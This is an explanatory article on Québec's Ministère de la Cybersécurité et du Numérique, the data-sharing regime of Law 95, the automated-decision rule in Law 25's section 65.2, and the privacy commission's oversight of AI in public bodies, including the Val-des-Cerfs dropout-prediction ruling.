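# Québec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique: government data sharing and AI in the public sector

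## The ministry, the two laws of 2021 and the privacy commission

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology) was the department of the Québec government responsible for digital services, information security and the sharing of data between public bodies. It opened on 1 January 2022. In autumn 2026 a new government moved its staff and responsibilities to the Treasury Board (Conseil du trésor), the cabinet committee that controls government spending and administration and has its own department. The move had taken effect by 2 November 2026, according to the regional radio station 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026), though the legislature still had to change the statutes.

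Two laws of 2021 govern most of what Québec's public bodies may do with data and with automated systems. Law 95 lets the government designate certain bodies as official sources, which collect data and pass it on to the rest of the administration. Law 25, a broad privacy reform, requires a public body to tell people when it has made a decision about them by automated processing alone. The Commission d'accès à l'information ("the Commission"), an independent authority, oversees the protection of personal information.

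### The names of the laws

A Québec statute begins as a numbered bill and receives a chapter number in that year's laws once it passes. The everyday name "Law 95" uses a bill number, while "Law 25" uses a chapter number.

| Common name | Bill | Chapter | Became law | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law 95 | Bill 95 | 2021, c. 22 | June 2021 | Added the data-sharing regime to the Information Resources Act |
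| Law 25 | Bill 64 | 2021, c. 25 | 22 September 2021 | Amended the Access Act and the private-sector privacy law |
| (none in common use) | Bill 6 | 2021, c. 33 | 3 December 2021 | Created the ministry |

Both of the main laws amend older ones, which public bodies have to consult from day to day. The Information Resources Act (chapter G-1.03 in Québec's permanent collection of statutes) governs how public bodies plan and manage their information technology. The Access Act (chapter A-2.1) gives everyone a right to see public bodies' documents and protects the personal information they hold. When Law 25 passed, the Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale announced in *Projet de loi no 64* (2021) that the law's provisions would come into force gradually. They did so in September of 2022, 2023 and 2024.

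Law 95 is easy to confuse with an earlier statute, the 2019 Act to foster the digital transformation of public administration (*Loi favorisant la transformation numérique de l'administration publique*, chapter T-11.003). The 2019 Act set special rules for handling personal information within technology projects that the government had designated as being of government-wide interest, whereas Law 95 created a standing regime that doesn't depend on a project. The 2019 Act remained in force after Law 95. Bill 6 amended it in December 2021, and the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Rapport annuel d'activités et de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) still lists it among the laws that give the Commission particular powers.

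### Personal information before 2021

Before Law 95, each public body kept its own files, and the Access Act limited what it could pass to another. Since 1982, section 59 of that act, the *Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 1982), has generally barred public bodies from communicating personal information without the consent of the person it concerns. Personal information is information about a natural person that can be used to identify them, directly or indirectly.

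Suppose a family moved and gave its new address to the ministry that paid it a benefit. That ministry could share the address with another ministry only with the family's consent or under a provision of the Act that made consent unnecessary.

Several such provisions let a body give information to its own lawyer, or to the public prosecutor, for a prosecution. A body could also give information to an agency responsible for preventing or detecting crime, if that agency needed it for a prosecution, and could share information in an emergency that endangered the person's life, health or safety. One police force could pass information to another. Since 2001 a body has also been able to warn people at serious risk of death or grave injury. For the prosecution and emergency exceptions, the body must first satisfy itself that the need is real, and its privacy officer must record the communication.

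Two other exceptions mattered more for the ordinary business of government. Section 67 allows a body to share information when this is necessary to apply a law in Québec. Section 68 allows a body to send information to another public body that needs it to carry out its functions or run a programme, and it also covers transfers needed to provide a service to the person concerned. Before Law 25, the two parties to a section 68 transfer had to put their agreement in writing and submit it to the Commission for its opinion. Law 25 replaced that opinion with a privacy impact assessment, a documented study of a project's effects on privacy. The parties must still send the agreement to the Commission, and it takes effect 30 days after the Commission receives it.

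The Act also restricts collection and internal use. Section 64 forbids a public body from collecting personal information that it doesn't need for its functions or for a programme it manages. A body may collect information for a partner with which it delivers a service, but only under a written agreement that names both bodies and sets out the purpose, the kind of information, the means and frequency of collection, the security measures and the duration. Within a public body, section 62 allows only employees who need personal information for their work to access it.

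The old law allowed sharing but provided no general channel for it. Officials had to find a legal ground for each flow of data, and often had to negotiate an agreement as well. These requirements slowed services down, but they also meant that someone had to justify each transfer before it happened.

### The founding of the ministry

The government introduced Bill 6 on 28 October 2021, and the National Assembly adopted it on 2 December. The *Loi édictant la Loi sur le ministère de la Cybersécurité* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2021) shows that most of the new ministry's work already existed in two other places.

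The new minister took over functions from two bodies, Infrastructures technologiques Québec and the Treasury Board. Infrastructures technologiques Québec was an agency that supplied public bodies with shared technology infrastructure and support systems. It was also their cloud broker, arranging a catalogue of cloud-computing offers from which they could buy. Bill 6 transferred these jobs to the minister and repealed the agency's founding statute. The minister also took over the Treasury Board president's functions concerning information resources, including digital transformation, information security and government digital data (a category that Law 95 had just defined). The Board's own responsibilities in this field went to the minister or to the government as a whole.

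The staff also came from the agency and the chief information officer's branch of the Treasury Board secretariat, whose teams were merged, according to the Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale's *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique verra le jour* (2021). Under Bill 6 the ministry's deputy minister, its top civil servant, became chief information officer for the whole government. That official is also the government digital data manager, and so is in charge of the data regime as well as the ministry's daily operations.

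The minister gained the power to set information-security requirements for other public bodies and order them to carry these out. Much of the rest of his mandate was to coordinate, advise and support. Bill 6 also gave him a dedicated fund to pay for shared infrastructure, services and digital projects. The Treasury Board kept some control over part of the money because it had to approve the prices the ministry charged other bodies.

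In the release of December 2021, the government explained that it wanted a single ministry because digital technology was a field of state action in its own right and the fight against cyberattacks was a priority mission of the state. It also recalled Premier François Legault's speech opening the parliamentary session on 19 October. Legault had promised to protect public data better against theft, to give citizens a digital identity, and to remove the barriers between government databases in order to serve the public better and make public management more efficient.

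That last promise ties the ministry to Law 95. Éric Caire, the minister delegate for digital transformation, said in the same release that the June 2021 changes to the Information Resources Act had already put several key elements in place. Bill 6 then moved responsibility for them to a department devoted entirely to digital affairs. As an announcement, the release is good evidence of the government's aims, but it gives no figures on what the divided arrangement had cost or what a merger would save, so it does little to show that a separate ministry was the way to meet those aims.

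### Who does what

From 2022 to autumn 2026 the ministry governed information resources. It set the direction for public bodies' technology, supplied shared infrastructure and administered the data regime, but it did not decide whether a body had broken the Access Act.

The Ministère du Conseil exécutif, the department that supports the premier and cabinet, issues guidance on that Act. A separate minister holds the portfolio for access to information and privacy. In 2021 Caire held both that portfolio and digital transformation, so he was responsible for moving data around government and for the rules protecting it. By October 2025 Jean-François Roberge held the privacy portfolio, and his other duties included immigration and the French language.

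The public body itself has the first duty to comply. By default, its highest-ranking person is responsible for access and privacy, but may delegate those jobs in writing to someone who can do them autonomously. Law 25 added an internal committee to support that work. The body must consult the committee from the start of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information, and carry out a privacy impact assessment for the project. The assessment should be proportionate to factors such as the sensitivity and quantity of the information.

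The two regimes don't apply to quite the same organisations. The Access Act covers ministries, government agencies, municipalities, school bodies, universities and health institutions, but not the courts. The Information Resources Act has its own list, which excludes municipalities. Since 2024, another statute (chapter R-22.1), which the Commission also oversees, has governed health and social services information held by that sector's bodies.

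### The Commission's two divisions

The Commission is both a tribunal and a supervisory body. Its adjudicative division hears cases from people who have asked a public body or a business to provide a document or correct information about them, and are unhappy with the answer. It first offers voluntary, confidential mediation. If the dispute remains unresolved, a member of the Commission hears both sides and decides the case.

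The oversight division investigates after a complaint or on its own initiative, and it carries out inspections. It can remind a body of its obligations, make recommendations or issue a binding order. It also receives notices of what the law calls confidentiality incidents, such as unauthorised access to personal information or its loss. If an incident carries a risk of serious harm, the public body must promptly notify the Commission and must also tell the people affected. The Commission can order the body to tell them if it has not. The division also examines agreements to communicate personal information without consent and gives opinions on bills and on planned information systems.

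The Commission d'accès à l'information writes that its investigations can end in administrative monetary penalties or penal sanctions. A ministry risks only penal sanctions, because the Access Act's chapter on sanctions provides only for penal offences. Administrative monetary penalties, which the Commission can impose without going to court, fall under the private-sector privacy law and apply to businesses.

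Fines under the Access Act are much smaller than the penalties businesses can face. An organisation that breaks the Act's rules on access to documents faces a fine of $3,000 to $30,000 (all amounts in Canadian dollars). The fine for unlawfully collecting or using personal information, or for failing to report an incident, is $15,000 to $150,000. A business can face an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a penal fine of up to $25 million or 4%.

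A penal fine also requires a prosecution and a conviction, and when the offender is a ministry, the fine mostly moves public money from one account to another. So the Commission's order is probably the more serious threat to a public body, since it can change what the body does with the data.

The Commission's size partly determines how often it can use these powers. On 31 March 2025 it had 102 staff and a spending budget of $13.1 million for its work on both public bodies and private businesses. The staff include ten members, whom the National Assembly appoints. Seven sit in the adjudicative division, two in the oversight division, and the president in both.

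| 2024–2025 | Received | Processed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to the adjudicative division | 2,866 | 2,636 |
| Complaints to the oversight division | 549 | 321 (includes investigations) |
| Notices of confidentiality incidents | 514 | 736 |
| Agreements to communicate personal information | 936 | 880 |

Complaints to the oversight division had risen by 227% in three years and had almost doubled in the last year alone. The Commission shortened its average handling time by 52 days that year, partly by sorting complaints by priority, but complaints still came in faster than it closed them. The oversight division issued only four decisions and preliminary notices that year. That number understates its work, because many files end with a reminder or some other informal step, but formal rulings against public bodies must still be rare.

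The ministry, by contrast, had more than 2,000 permanent and temporary employees, according to 95.7 KYK. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of the ministry's employees ran networks and data centres.

In June 2026 the Commission published its latest five-year report on the laws it oversees, with 74 recommendations (Commission d'accès à l'information, *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026*, 2026). In a summary, it repeated an earlier call for deep reform of the Access Act to increase transparency and make documents easier to obtain (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2026). In that autumn's election campaign, the Parti Québécois was the only party to propose more resources for the Commission, according to the comparison of platforms in Hackfest Communication's *Élection québécoise 2026*. The party has since formed the government.

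## Sharing data between public bodies under Law 95

Law 95's official sources gave the Québec government a general channel for sharing data, which the Access Act had never provided. Sonia LeBel, president of the Treasury Board, and Éric Caire put the bill to cabinet in April 2021. In their memorandum, *Projet de loi modifiant la Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion*, LeBel and Caire (2021) explained that transfers to and from an official source would count as applying a law in Québec, which the Access Act already recognised as a ground for sharing. Public bodies would therefore not need to negotiate agreements with one another.

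### The data and the seven purposes

The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Bill 95* (2021) enacted the data-sharing rules as sections 12.10 to 12.21 of the Information Resources Act. Section 12.10 defines government digital data as any information that a public body holds on a technological medium. The Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources informationnelles* (2011) lists ministries, school service centres, colleges, universities, public health institutions and the provincial police among the public bodies.

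The definition excludes information under the control of a court or another body exercising adjudicative functions, as well as any information the government excludes by regulation. The Act suggests that such a regulation could cover information that bodies may withhold under the Access Act, but this information is not excluded until the government makes the regulation. Personal information is included by default.

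"Mobility" means communicating the data between public bodies. "Valorization" means developing the data within the public administration, and excludes selling or otherwise disposing of it. Both require an "administrative or public service purpose", which can be any of these:

- making services for citizens or businesses simpler or more efficient
- supporting the state's missions, or services and missions that several bodies share
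- carrying out a mandate under a law, or a government-wide initiative
- planning, managing, assessing or controlling resources, programmes or services
- producing information to help a minister or the government make decisions
- checking whether a person is eligible for a programme or measure
- research and development

This list covers nearly all government work. For personal information, section 12.15 also requires the purposes to be in the public interest or to benefit the people concerned, which rules out little. The tighter limits are that the designation order must specify the data and the purposes, and that each transfer must be necessary for those purposes.

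Section 12.10 describes the data as a strategic asset and declares its mobility and valorization to be of government-wide interest. Under the same section, this declaration doesn't change public bodies' obligations or people's rights regarding personal information. On a plain reading, section 12.15 still requires public bodies to give personal information to an official source despite this caveat.

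### From designation to transfer

Under section 12.14, the cabinet designates an official source by order. The minister in charge of digital affairs and the minister responsible for the body that holds the data must both recommend the designation. The order can also name bodies that must supply data to the source or obtain data from it. The Commission has no vote on the designation.

Before handling any personal information in its new role, the source must carry out a privacy impact assessment and send it to the Commission. It must also write governance rules covering how it keeps and destroys the information, what its staff may do with it and how it handles complaints. The source only has to send these rules to the Commission. Section 12.16, as enacted in 2021, required the Commission to approve them and reapprove them every two years, but Bill 38 (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Projet de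 loi no 38*, 2024) removed both requirements on 6 December 2023.

The government digital data manager then authorises the mobility or valorization of the data under section 12.12, for a purpose specified in the order. The manager also keeps a consolidated inventory of public bodies' data and checks its quality and security, with the help of delegated managers attached to those bodies.

Section 12.15 requires public bodies to use or send data in a form that doesn't directly identify people when that form can serve the purpose. This requirement is weaker than anonymisation. A file that replaces names with codes would probably comply, even if someone could still identify the people by combining it with other data.

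The source must report to the Commission within 45 days of the end of each fiscal year on the personal information it has collected, used or communicated (section 12.17). The report covers where the information came from, which bodies received it, for what purposes and on what terms, and how the source protected it. Section 12.18 requires the source to publish both the report and the governance rules on its website. Contractors who receive the personal information must undergo an external audit under section 12.19. The minister can exempt some cases but must publish the exemption criteria.

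Section 12.20 lets the data manager tell a public body to publish open data. Section 12.21 lets the government make regulations on inventories, data quality, exclusions and the manager's authorisations.

### The end of prior approval

The Commission d'accès à l'information opposed Bill 38's change in its brief to the National Assembly, *Projet de loi no 38* (2023). It argued that an official source concentrates a great deal of sensitive information in one place and can use it without consent, in ways not foreseen when people supplied it. Approval let the Commission correct weak rules before any data moved. Without it, the Commission would have to rely on its general powers to investigate and issue orders, and an order to stop using data could interrupt a public service.

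The government presented Bill 38 as a way to speed up digital transformation and strengthen information security, according to CNW's *Adoption du projet de loi no 38* (2023). Prior approval had been slow, but the Commission reported that its exchanges with the ministry, the only body then seeking approval, had notably improved the ministry's rules. It also reported that it was still waiting for some of the ministry's final documents.

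After December 2023, section 12.16 no longer required any independent body to approve transfers of personal information in advance. This change mattered more because the ministry was involved at so many stages. Its minister recommended designations, its deputy minister authorised transfers as data manager, and the ministry itself became the first official source.

### A hypothetical benefit check

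Suppose a ministry creates a housing allowance for low-income families. It wants to check their income with Revenu Québec, the revenue agency, instead of asking every family for its tax papers. (This example is invented.)

The cabinet would designate the agency as an official source, specify the data (say, family income for the last tax year) and the purpose (checking eligibility), and name the ministry as a recipient. The agency would send its privacy impact assessment and governance rules to the Commission. The data manager would then authorise the transfer.

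The agency would also need permission under the Tax Administration Act, which separately protects tax files. Law 95 amended that act to allow this. When the agency is an official source, section 69.0.0.16.1 lets it share information from a tax file, without the person's consent, with a body mentioned in the order. Only staff who need the information for their duties may see it, and the ministry may use it only for the purposes in the order. The ministry couldn't search the same files for people who owed it money unless the cabinet had specified that purpose too.

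The rule about direct identification would do little to protect privacy here, because the ministry has to know whose income it is checking. It would help more if the agency confirmed only whether a family's income was below the limit. LeBel and Caire complained that public bodies exchanged data when a simple validation might have been enough. The Act doesn't expressly require a yes-or-no answer, so anyone arguing for one would have to show that the full figure wasn't necessary.

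If another body is the official source and obtains tax data from the agency, section 69.1.1 of the Tax Administration Act, also added by Law 95, requires the Commission to approve that body's governance rules every two years. Bill 38 did not amend this section, so after 2023 the Commission still had to approve the rules when another official source obtained tax data from the agency, but not when the agency was itself the source. Bill 82, as published by Publications du Québec, amended the Tax Administration Act in 2025, so the current wording of section 69.1.1 may differ.

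### The ministry as official source

Only one designation is easy to find in the public record. On 25 May 2022, the cabinet designated the ministry as the official source for the Government Authentication Service, through which people prove their identity when they use government services online. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 870-2022* (2022) lists the data for a new identity register, all of which the Régie de l'assurance maladie du Québec, the public health insurance board, already held:

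- name
- husband's name, for women who married before 2 April 1981
- date of birth
- date of death
- home address and its history
- an indicator that the person has someone acting on their behalf
- health insurance number
- social insurance number and its history
- the board's own identifier for the person

The order relies on the first three of the seven purposes: simplifying services, supporting shared services or missions, and carrying out a mandate or government-wide initiative. It doesn't include research and development or checking eligibility for benefits.

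In *Désignation du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*, Caire and Christian Dubé, the health minister, explained to cabinet why the ministry would be the first official source under the Act. The health insurance board and Revenu Québec each had data on much of the population, but neither was responsible for identifying people who didn't use its own services. The government had first planned to use the 2019 Act on digital transformation, but that act didn't give access to tax information.

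The service finds a person in the register, then asks for two "secrets" that the person shares with the state, such as the number on a tax assessment notice and the reference number on a health insurance card or driver's licence. Someone who can't supply the second secret can receive a single-use code by post. With the person's consent, the service checks the secrets with the bodies that hold them.

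Caire and Dubé promised that the ministry would not use anyone's data without consent, but it would build the register by first copying the health insurance board's identity data in bulk, including data on people who might never use the service. The ministers acknowledged that they could have added each person at sign-up, but they chose the bulk copy to guarantee that the data would be available when someone logged in.

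By 21 November 2023, eighteen months after the designation, the Commission d'accès à l'information had still not approved the ministry's governance rules. The approval requirement ended two weeks later. The Commission described the ministry's request as the only one pending and said other official sources were still to be designated, so it may never have approved any source's rules under section 12.16.

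The ministry had another way to obtain the data. Publications du Québec lists an October 2022 order, later extended, that designated the health insurance board to share personal information with the ministry. It also lists another 2022 order on the register that cites the identity programme's status as a project of government interest, which suggests that the 2019 Act was the legal basis. If so, the board could supply data for the project without waiting for the Commission's approval under Law 95.

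### The digital identity law of 2025

The National Assembly adopted Bill 82, the *Loi concernant l'identité numérique nationale et modifiant d'autres dispositions* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2025), on 22 October 2025. It makes the minister responsible for governing and centrally managing a national digital identity, and it amends the Information Resources Act.

The most important data-sharing proposal was that public bodies should use data that an official source already holds instead of asking people for it again. *Vers des services numériques plus efficaces et sécuritaires* (Cabinet du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024) announced this when the government introduced the bill. Under Law 95, the cabinet could already impose such a duty on particular bodies through a designation order, but the proposal would make it the normal practice.

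The civil liberties group Ligue des droits et libertés (2025) thought the bill mainly made permanent what the government had already set up by order, including the register, the official source and the requirement that public bodies use the authentication service. The public service union SFPQ objected that Bill 38 had already taken powers over the official source away from the Commission, which the union called the only watchdog. *Quebec*, by the industry association DIACC, lists voluntary participation and a ban on profiling or surveillance among the law's principles, and reports that the authentication service is still operating and that a digital wallet should follow by 2028.

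### Health information

Law 95 gave the health minister more control over data held by the health ministry and the bodies in its portfolio. Only that minister has to recommend the designation of an official source for such data. LeBel and Caire attributed this to the nature of the information, the complexity of the rules protecting it and the health ministry's work on reforming those rules. Law 95 also amended the health statutes so that the health insurance board and health institutions could exchange information with official sources.

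The later health information law (chapter R-22.1) removed health information held by health-sector bodies from the Access Act, according to the consolidated text on LégisQuébec. Section 90 of the health information law requires the health minister to make a regulation on how those bodies govern their information, including its mobility and valorization. When making it, the minister must take account of the directives and standards made under the Information Resources Act. Section 12.10 of that Act also requires bodies to consider the other rules that protect the data. Together, these provisions seem to keep the official source procedure available for health data, subject to the health law's protections instead of the Access Act's.

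### The objections of 2021

In May 2021 Québec's federation of medical specialists, which represents more than 10,000 doctors, warned that ministries could share information regardless of why they had collected it. *Mémoire de la Fédération des médecins spécialistes du Québec* (2021) called the seven purposes far too broad. The federation asked the legislature to exclude medical information from government digital data, and wanted health data shared only with explicit consent or after anonymisation.

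The legislature kept the seven purposes essentially unchanged from the cabinet memorandum and didn't exclude medical information. The Commission confirmed in 2023 that the federation was also right about reuse. The Act allows reuse under certain conditions. For example, the cabinet must state the new purpose publicly, but nobody has to ask the people concerned. In practice, the 2022 designation covered names, addresses and identification numbers from the health insurance board, but no diagnoses or treatment records.

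LeBel and Caire argued that public bodies kept asking people for information the state already had, that their sharing agreements protected data unevenly, and that nobody knew the full extent of what they exchanged. They also said duplicate databases raised costs and gave attackers more targets. These are plausible reasons for common rules, but the memorandum gives no figures on the duplication or the savings, and the first designation created another large database. The ministers also admitted that some bodies were much better at cybersecurity than others, which supports the federation's advice to fix security before expanding sharing.

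The SFPQ, a union with about 40,000 members, objected that the legislature had invited only a handful of technology specialists and public institutions to speak. Its *Avis sur le projet de loi no 95* (2021) raised the possibility that the government would sell people's data. The union acknowledged that the definition of valorization rules out a sale under this regime, but added that this was true only for the time being and that some ministers then in office had been open to the idea.

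The union's concern about staff surveillance is harder to dismiss. It described how the transport ministry had judged employees' work using road cameras and vehicle GPS that were installed to locate patrols near incidents. One of the seven purposes is the management and control of resources, which could be read to include staff. An order would still have to specify the data and the purpose, but the Act contains no rule against monitoring employees.

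### Training and running AI on shared data

The SFPQ also argued that encouraging data mobility and valorization would make it easier to bring automated systems into public services. It asked for a section on AI in the bill. The legislature didn't add one, and sections 12.10 to 12.21 never mention AI.

Whether Law 95 allows public bodies to use government data for AI is a matter of interpretation. Training a model on government records could reasonably count as "developing" the data, and building the model could count as research and development. Using a finished model to check benefit claims would fit the eligibility purpose. In each case, a cabinet order would have to cover the data and the purpose, and the use of personal information would have to be necessary. The 2022 order would not cover a general research model, because it limits use of the identity data to the authentication service.

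The rule on direct identification would affect training a model more than using it. Developers can often train a model on records without names, but a public body deciding someone's claim needs to know who that person is.

Valorization has to take place within the public administration, but it is clear from section 12.19 that contractors will handle some of the data. If a company trained a model on that data and kept the model after its contract ended, it might have obtained much of the data's value without buying the data. The Act doesn't specify whether this would count as disposing of the data.

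## Automated decisions under Law 25 and the Commission's oversight

Before Law 25's rule on automated decisions took effect, the Commission ruled on a predictive tool that a public body had built from its own records. The Val-des-Cerfs school service centre, which administers public schools, had hired the consulting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton to develop the tool, which was meant to identify sixth-grade pupils at high risk of dropping out within three years. The Commission d'accès à l'information (2022) opened an investigation on its own initiative in February 2019, after a newspaper reported on the project, and issued its decision on 9 November 2022.

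### The Val-des-Cerfs decision

The tool combined and compared more than 300 types of raw data from the centre's database to produce indicators of dropout risk. Before giving the firm a copy of the database, the centre removed 80 items it considered sensitive, including the identities of pupils and parents, their contact details and their usernames. The firm sent back an Excel file that listed pupils by record number, with each pupil's level of risk and the factors behind it. Anyone with access to the centre's database could match the record numbers to names.

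The Commission held that the data given to the firm was still personal information. To anonymise information, a body must make it irreversibly impossible to identify the person, directly or indirectly. The centre's changes to the data were reversible, and the information gathered over a pupil's schooling could still reveal who the pupil was.

Neither the pupils nor their parents had consented to this use of the data, but the Commission accepted it. A public body may reuse personal information without consent for a compatible purpose, which must have a relevant and direct link to the original one. The centre had collected the data to help pupils succeed, and the Commission found that early detection of dropout risk served the same goal. This is a generous reading, since a school could defend almost any predictive tool in the same way.

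The centre argued that it had collected nothing and had only made better use of data it already held, which it called valorization. The Commission agreed that this was valorization but held that it was also a collection of personal information, because the tool produced new information rather than just extracting existing records. A person could have worked out the predictions only by comparing a very large quantity of data, with advanced knowledge of statistics. The predictions would also build a profile of each pupil that could influence later decisions about them.

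The centre therefore had to be able to show that the collection was necessary, meaning that it served a legitimate, real and important objective and that the intrusion on privacy was proportionate to that objective. The Commission reminded the centre of this test but didn't rule on whether the tool met it. The centre also had to inform the parents. It replied that parents already received monthly news of any difficulties at school, but the Commission found that parents didn't learn from this that an AI system was generating predictions about their children.

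The Commission's only binding order required the centre to inform the parents about the project and its aim, the use of their children's data, the new information the tool had created, who had seen it, and their rights to see and correct it. The Commission invited the centre to destroy the Excel file, which the centre had planned to keep for five years, and recommended a privacy impact assessment before any school used the tool.

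The Commission did not prohibit the tool. Its ruling covers only the development phase, because the centre still owned the tool and had not yet decided how schools would use it. The order came four years after the newspaper article, when the sixth-graders of 2018 were well into secondary school.

The reasoning applies beyond schools. If a body uses data shared under Law 95 to score people, it may be collecting new information about them even though the government already held every input. But the Commission wasn't applying Law 95 in this case, and it took the word "valorization" from the centre's argument.

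### Section 65.2

Law 25 added section 65.2 to the Access Act, and the section has been in force since 22 September 2023. It applies when a public body uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" of that information. The section, as published in the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Accès aux documents des organismes publics*, doesn't define a decision or specify how much human involvement would take one outside the rule.

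The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, a guide for public bodies, fills this gap with four questions:

1. Is the body making a decision about a natural person, for example by choosing between several options?
2. Will the decision have effects on that person?
3. Does the decision rely on personal information?
4. Does it rely exclusively on automated processing, with no human intervention that has a real effect?

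According to the guide, section 65.2 doesn't apply if the answer to any of these questions is no. The guide's examples of effects include a refused grant, loan or bursary, a cancelled contract, a rejected job or school application, and a change in someone's access to health services.

The guide is slightly narrower than the statute, which doesn't require that a decision have effects. This will rarely matter, because few people will contest a decision that doesn't affect them. The guide's wording on human intervention matters more, because it means that a body can't avoid the rule just by putting an employee somewhere in the process. But the guide is the government's own interpretation, and the Commission could reach a different one.

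When section 65.2 applies, the body must do two things whether or not the person asks:

- tell the person that the decision was exclusively automated, no later than when it informs them of the decision
- give them an opportunity to present observations to an employee who is able to review the decision

If the person asks, the body must also tell them:

- what personal information it used
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters that led to it
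- that they have a right to have the information corrected

The guide adds that the notice should include whatever the person needs in order to be heard, such as the employee's contact details.

Section 65.2 gives people rights to an explanation and a hearing, but it doesn't let them refuse automated processing or demand that a human make the initial decision. It also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't suspend the decision while the employee considers the person's observations.

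Other duties arise earlier, when the body develops the system. The privacy impact assessment under section 63.5 would cover practically every system that can make these decisions. The guide also recommends an algorithmic impact assessment, particularly to avoid bias, but the Act doesn't require one. A privacy assessment that concentrated on the handling of data could miss unfair decisions. For example, a system might use only the information it needs, store it securely and delete it on time, yet wrongly refuse applicants from one region twice as often as those from another.

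### A student aid refusal in three versions

In a hypothetical case, Léa applies for a bursary from a programme that refuses students whose parents earn more than a certain amount. The ministry that runs the programme obtains her parents' income from another public body.

The program compares the income with the limit and sends Léa a refusal letter without any employee taking part. The answer to all four questions is yes, so section 65.2 applies. The ministry must tell her in the letter that the decision was exclusively automated, and it must let her put her case to an employee who can review the decision.

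Léa asks what information the program used and learns that the income belongs to another family with the same surname. Under section 89, she can require the ministry to correct inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal information. She must ask in writing, and the ministry has 20 days to respond, which it can extend by 10. If it misses the deadline, the law treats this as a refusal, which she can ask the Commission to review. The ministry would then have to prove that its file needs no correction, unless the information came from Léa or was supplied with her agreement.

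Correcting the file doesn't automatically reverse the refusal, so Léa also needs the employee's review. If the recorded income was right but she thinks the limit is unfair, the right to correction won't help her. She can raise this with the employee, but the employee may have no power to change the programme's rules.

**An official approves every result.** Now the program recommends a refusal and an official clicks to confirm it. Over a year, the official approves 4,000 results and changes none. Whether section 65.2 applies is disputable. Léa could argue that the decision is exclusively automated under the government's own test because the official has no real effect on the outcome. The ministry could answer that the official was free to disagree and never found a reason to.

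The approval rate alone can't show whether an official is meaningfully intervening. If the rule is a simple comparison and the data is good, a careful official might also approve everything. It would help to know whether the official opens the file, how long each approval takes, and whether the official has the authority and information to reach a different result. An official who spends five seconds on each case and sees only the recommendation is probably not meaningfully intervening.

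Léa would have trouble even starting this argument, because a ministry that considers the decision to be made by a human won't send her the notice. Without it, she may never learn that software was involved.

**Software only ranks the files.** The program scores each application by how likely it is to contain an error, and officials review the highest-scoring ones first. An official reads Léa's file, checks the income herself, and refuses the application. Section 65.2 doesn't apply, because a human made the decision.

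The ranking can still hurt Léa. The official may read her file more suspiciously because of its score, or her file may be at the bottom of the pile and wait until after term has started. Under the reasoning in the Val-des-Cerfs decision, the score would be new personal information, so the ministry would have to show that it needed the score and inform her about it. But she would have no right under section 65.2 to learn the main factors behind it.

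If the ministry automatically refused every application below a certain score, those refusals would be automated decisions, even if the ministry still called the program a ranking tool.

### Simple software and AI that doesn't decide

Section 65.2 refers to automated processing and never mentions AI. A program that compares an income with a limit could be a single line of code, written by a person and easy to explain, and the section would cover it just as it would a neural network. This makes sense for the applicant, since a wrong figure produces a wrong refusal in either system. Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026), in *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics*, a brief from the research network Obvia to Québec's ombudsman, likewise note that many of the problems they discuss concern automated systems whether or not these use AI.

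But much of the AI in government probably falls outside the section. Nantel and colleagues report that the government's public inventory lists 258 algorithms. Their examples include tools that support dropout prevention, help the Public Curator select files for examination, and help Revenu Québec detect and prioritise files at risk of tax non-compliance. From these descriptions, all three seem to guide employees' work rather than decide cases, much like the third version of Léa's application. The inventory entries lack the detail to show how often employees depart from what the tools suggest.

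Relying on people to use their rights also has a weakness, according to the brief, because some have difficulty understanding automated decisions, spotting errors and contesting them, especially if they have little money or little experience with digital services. Section 65.2 guarantees them a notice, but they have to ask for the explanation, and the people who most need it may be less likely than others to ask.

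### The Commission's work since 2023

A general search found no decision in which the Commission applied section 65.2, although the Commission's full collection of rulings may contain one. Public bodies therefore have no prominent ruling on the approving official's role or on how detailed an explanation must be. The Val-des-Cerfs decision is the clearest guide to how the Commission treats AI in a public body, but it predates section 65.2 and concerned a tool that had not yet influenced any decision about a pupil.

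The lack of a prominent decision doesn't mean that public bodies are complying. The section is only three years old, and the second version of Léa's case shows why people might not complain. The Commission can investigate on its own initiative, as it did at Val-des-Cerfs, but it has few staff for the number of bodies it oversees.

The Commission has also tried to influence systems before public bodies adopt them. In June 2023, three months before section 65.2 took effect, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2023) gave an opinion on a planned system for storing and communicating education data. It recommended assessing the risks to pupils and their parents beforehand and limiting the minister's power to make school bodies use technology services he designates, including AI systems. The Val-des-Cerfs centre had chosen its own tool, but a minister with a power like this could impose one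 tool on many school bodies at once, and any mistake in it could affect them all.

The Commission's most visible recent AI case concerned a business, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2026 the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) announced the results of its joint investigation into the company with other privacy authorities. The Commission's president, Lise Girard, said that innovation alone could not justify infringing fundamental rights. The principle would apply equally to a ministry, but the investigation fell under private-sector law and doesn't show how the Commission would enforce section 65.2.

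### The 2026 recommendations

The Commission d'accès à l'information returned to AI in its five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026). The second chapter, on personal information, contains 38 of the report's 74 recommendations. None of them would amend section 65.2. The Commission concentrates instead on what happens before a decision, when a system creates information about someone and a public body decides whether to use the system.

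Several recommendations would write the Val-des-Cerfs reasoning into law. The legislature would specify that creating or inferring personal information counts as collecting it and triggers the duty to inform people. The definition of personal information would expressly include inferences made by profiling, which means using someone's information to assess characteristics such as their health, behaviour or economic situation.

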